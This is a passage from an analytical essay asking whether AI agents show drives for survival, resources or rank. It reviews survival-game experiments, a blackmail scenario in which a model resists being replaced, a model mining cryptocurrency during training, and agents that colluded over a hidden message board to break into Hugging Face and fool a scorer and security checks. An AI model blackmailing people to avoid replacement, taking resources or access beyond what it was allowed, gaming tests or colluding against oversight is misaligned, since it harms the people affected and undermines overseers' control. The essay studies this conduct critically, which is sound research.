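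Such an emulation would also show that a system without a body to maintain can have lasting drives of its own. The simulated lawyer would not need to eat, but she would still get hungry unless the engineers changed her. They might be able to turn down her hunger, or the simulated hormones that affect her competitiveness. She might object if they also turned down her ambition, because she may regard it as part of who she is.

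## What have AI agents done so far, and does it show a drive?

Nobody has emulated an ambitious lawyer, so evidence about drives in machines has to come from the agents that companies and researchers already run. Some of these agents have killed simulated rivals for their food, blackmailed a fictional executive, mined cryptocurrency without being asked, and broken into another company's computers. Like the warehouse agent's request for forty processors, any of these actions could come from a drive, an instrumental goal or imitation.

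### Tests for a drive

Five questions help to tell the explanations apart.

| | Drive | Instrumental goal | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent seek a resource it knows is useless? | Yes | No | Only if the character it plays would |
| Does it continue after finishing its task? | Yes | Only if it expects another task | Only if the story continues |
| Does it act the same way when the prompt suggests no story? | Yes | Yes, if the resource is useful | Usually not |
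| Does it act the same way in unrelated settings? | Yes | Only where the resource is useful | It depends on the role |
| Does it accept a worse result on its task? | Often | No | Only if the character would |

Whether seeking a resource shows a drive depends partly on what the agent believes, since an agent that wrongly thinks the resource will help may seek it as a means rather than for its own sake. A habit can also look like a drive. To distinguish them, researchers can block the agent's usual way of getting the resource and see whether it finds another.

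### When the prompt suggests a story

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which agents gather food on a grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and gained 50 when it found food. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions included these rules but no goal.

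In the harshest test, two neighbouring agents had 20 units each and there was no food. Masumori and Ikegami ran it with eight models, with and without a sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" | Shared | Shared, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
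| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the eight models never attacked. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only six trials per condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a gap that large would still occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

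Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in the "game" because it has a genuine survival instinct, which matters less when death is only pretend. But the simulation was the same both times, and one sentence seems to have changed how the model behaved, as we would expect if it was playing whichever character the wording suggested. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often with either wording, which is better evidence of a stable tendency, though six trials are too few to establish one.

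The instructions also suggested a struggle for survival. They said each agent could "attack and kill" others, listed its parent and descendants, and asked for its thoughts and feelings. Replacing "kill" with milder words made little difference in preliminary tests. Some agents then wrote like characters in a survival story, and one told its victim "No hard feelings." Masumori and Ikegami think the models learned to put survival first from human writing. They leave open whether the models have formed goals or are matching patterns in that writing.

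Anthropic's 2025 experiments on what it calls *agentic misalignment* used more elaborate stories. In one, Claude managed email for a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to replace it. It found evidence that he was having an affair and threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the plan. According to Anthropic's summary, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major developer that Anthropic tested were sometimes willing to do harm when they had enough freedom and faced obstacles to their goals. They resorted to blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic knew of no such case outside experiments at the time.

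In his essay for Human Progress, Boudry objects that nearly every detail of the story pointed towards blackmail. The emails described the replacement as permanent erasure, and sympathetic colleagues wrote about it as if a friend were about to be executed. He quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who argues that a model will write like a rogue AI when its prompt is a story about one, much as it would write love scenes for a romance.

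Anthropic's summary attributes the harmful actions to deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion. The models are therefore unlikely to have resorted to blackmail by mistake, but this does not answer Boudry, because a model playing the villain in a thriller would also reason strategically. A better reply is that a model playing a blackmailer can do real harm when it controls a real email account. Boudry accepts this, and he would not give today's agents unrestricted access to anyone's email or bank account. Real inboxes also contain affairs, grudges and plans to replace software, so an agent could find material for such a story at work.

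The objection therefore weakens the evidence for a drive more than the case for caution. Claude might also have resisted replacement because staying in place would help it achieve an assigned goal. An experimenter could test these explanations by removing the affair and the grieving colleagues, and giving the agent a successor that would do the same job equally well. An agent playing a part in a thriller would then have far fewer cues to follow, and one that cared only about the job would have no reason to resist. If the agent still looked for ways to avoid replacement, a drive to survive would be a more likely explanation.

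Newer models seem to do better on tests like these. Boudry cites Will Rinehart, who points to this improvement and argues that competition has pushed companies to make their models better behaved. But some of the improvement could come from models learning to recognise a test, as Ofria's self-copying programs did.

### When survival conflicts with the task

In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. When the route was safe, GPT-4o-mini complied in only half of trials and the other seven models always complied. When the only route crossed poison, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

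Masumori and Ikegami conclude that a survival instinct can override an agent's instructions, but an agent that cared only about the treasure would also have had no reason to set out if it foresaw dying before it got there. The agents were told in their instructions that they would die soon after stepping on the poison. The three models that always complied advanced only about 7 squares on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, so the poison probably killed them before they reached the treasure.

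A better test would use a slower poison that killed the agent just after it collected the treasure. An agent that wanted only to complete the task should go for the treasure, while one with a strong drive to survive should refuse.

In Masumori and Ikegami's experiments, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked and never refused to cross the poison. These results don't fit well with their warning that larger models are more aggressive. More capable models didn't seem more concerned with survival, at least among the eight tested, which are now more than a year old.

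### When a resource has no clear use

Observing agents that already have plenty is a more direct test of a drive for resources. In a version of the simulated world with two rich patches of food, Masumori and Ikegami capped the population at 60 agents. Once GPT-4.1-mini agents had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, they mostly stayed where they were, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

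The GPT-4.1-mini agents behaved like animals that had eaten enough, or like planners with no further use for food. Masumori and Ikegami see a persistent drive to explore in GPT-4o. However, exploring is not a way to hoard, because moving uses twice as much energy as staying still. Exploring could also be prudent if the food might run out.

Business simulations let agents accumulate money over much longer periods. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine, which involves acquiring capital and managing resources. Each step is simple, but agents often did worse as the simulation went on. According to *AutoVend* (2026), a later version lasts a simulated year, and in its Arena several agents compete with each other, each running one machine.

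Making money is the agent's job in these simulations, so a large profit doesn't show whether it wants money for its own sake. Neither does the decline over long runs, since an agent could want money and still lose track of its stock. A more informative simulation could tell the agent after the year ended that its balance no longer counted, then let it choose between shutting the machine and continuing to sell. An agent that only wanted to do its job would have no reason to prefer selling.

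The case that looks most like a drive for resources comes from a model called ROME. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report by its developers, describes how they trained it by reinforcement learning to write software and do other multi-step tasks. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the developers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the alerts recurred over several training runs, at times when the agent was running code. The developers found from the logs that the agent had started the activity itself. It had used some of the graphics processors provided for training to mine cryptocurrency, which was neither requested in the task prompts nor needed for the tasks.

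ROME's developers call the mining an "instrumental side effect" of training, but they do not identify a goal that the money would have served. If it served none, the mining was not instrumental in the sense used here. That leaves at least three possibilities:

- The agent may have imitated people. ROME learned from about a million collections of published code and from records of people typing commands. People who gain access to someone else's servers often install mining software, so the agent may have continued a familiar sequence of commands.
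- The agent may have acquired a habit by accident. If it happened to mine during an attempt that also solved the task, training could have strengthened both the useful steps and the mining.
- The agent may have had a drive to acquire money or computing power.

In their account of the incident, the developers do not say how often the agent mined, what it wrote before doing so, or whether it could spend the proceeds. The evidence of a drive would be stronger if the agent had guarded its coins, kept mining after it finished its tasks, or looked for another way to get money when the firewall blocked the first. They responded by creating training examples in which agents completed similar tasks safely.

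### The break-in at Hugging Face

There is much more evidence about the motives behind a break-in in July 2026. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. To pass a task, an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's makers meant every task to be solvable this way, but they estimate that 30 to 40 per cent are not.

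OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The most detailed study of why they did it is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI analysing more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

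METR found that most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Initial reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had said the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. The agents had already found a way to work out the flags, but they expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. They were looking for data at Hugging Face that might help them fool the scorer.

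METR had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
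| Resetting the program they had to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labelled about 60 per cent of the agents as mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30 per cent as mainly seeking solutions or records. METR did not have time to check these labels closely.

Two thirds of the agents wanted infrastructure or credentials, which could suggest a desire for resources, but the agents usually expected whatever they gained to help someone pass the test. One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the programs it had to hack. It sent other agents to look for a connection, and seemed to lose interest in the attack when they found none. An agent with a drive for access would have had reason to continue. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have stopped because it ran out of computing budget.

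Other agents had no clear idea how the break-in would help and hoped to find something useful. Turner predicts that agents which value power for its own sake will seek it without an apparent larger plan, and this behavior resembles that. But it could also be prudence. Information about a scorer could help hundreds of agents at once, so even a small chance of finding it might have seemed worth pursuing.

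The scorer that the agents feared did not exist. OpenAI did not check how the agents had obtained their flags, so they could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Their written reasoning shows that they thought they needed the access, so they do not fail the test for an instrumental goal. Someone who saw only the attack might have concluded that they wanted access for its own sake, since they did not actually need it.

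Krier's objection applies less well here than to the blackmail experiment. Nobody wrote the agents a story about a break-in, and their instructions were to use only the intended weakness. But agents that found the message board joined a story already in progress, with teams, deadlines and sacrifices. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began soon took part. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

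The agents also took risks for one another. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might give the others useful information. One that still had a very large computing budget agreed to end its run early because it believed the scorer would fail it anyway, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Another dropped a similar experiment after estimating that it had less than a 5 per cent chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20 per cent chance of ruining its own result.

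Both decisions make sense for agents that valued staying in operation mainly as a way to pass their tasks. An agent with a strong drive to survive should have been much harder to recruit. But some agents helped others while noting that they would gain nothing, which a goal of passing their own task cannot explain. They may have wanted every agent to pass, or been imitating loyal colleagues. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have been doing what training had rewarded. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

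If these agents had a drive, it was most likely a drive for passing scores. They pursued a pass even when they knew they were breaking the rules, so they were not simply following instructions. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described similar cases in which agents escaped restrictions to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Cheating in many settings would fit a lasting desire to pass tests, which reinforcement learning could plausibly produce. But agents usually cheat on tests they have been told to pass. To find out whether they want the score for its own sake, researchers would have to offer them a score unrelated to the task.

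There is little sign that the agents were planning to keep power over people after the test. METR found many attempts to fool the automated scorer and get past automatic security checks, but only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from humans. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another refused to let the group email a researcher for access to his data because it considered this manipulative. Such restraint was rare. Between three and six agents considered alerting people to what was happening, but none did.

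METR's evidence has some serious weaknesses. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it was deliberately misleading. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove confidential information from their report. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called these terms extremely restrictive and argued that OpenAI should have allowed a neutral party full access.

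### Did the agents compete for rank?

The message board had much of what a status hierarchy needs. Agents used names, remembered who had done what, and took orders from coordinators. METR did not include rank-seeking among the motives it looked for, so we can't tell from its figures whether any agent wanted to rank above the others, though its descriptions of particular agents offer some clues.

The most prominent coordinator sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work from it, directly or through others. Like a human leader with prestige, it had little power to force anyone to obey. It did have a large computing budget and detailed notes from the agent that had started the board. Other agents may have followed it because it was useful, or because language models have learned to defer to whoever is in charge, as copies labelled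 "junior" did in Barkett's experiment.

The agent that started the board willingly gave up its leading position. About ten hours after the board began, a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself and promised credit for any notes it received. The founder sent its findings and reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research. An agent that wanted rank would have had a reason to keep its position, or at least to withhold some of what it knew. Human researchers might promise each other credit in the same way, so the newcomer may have picked up the habit from human writing.

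Disputes over control also seem to have been about getting the work done. In one team, a single agent was responsible for a shared file. When the file disappeared and that agent stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and put up a replacement. The first agent later thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent was alarmed to find that someone had overwritten its work, but it said the problem was that the wrong program would now run.

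Towards the end, some agents began signing messages cryptographically, after one accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures, and the group sent 429 signed messages. METR thinks the signatures were mainly for checking whether an order to proceed or stop was genuine. Reliable identities would also help an agent build a reputation, just as hens need to recognise one another to keep a pecking order.

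METR describes one agent that considered keeping a method to itself for a while. The reason it gave was that a swarm of other agents might use the method and get it blocked. It did not mention staying ahead of the other agents, which could have been a sign of rivalry.
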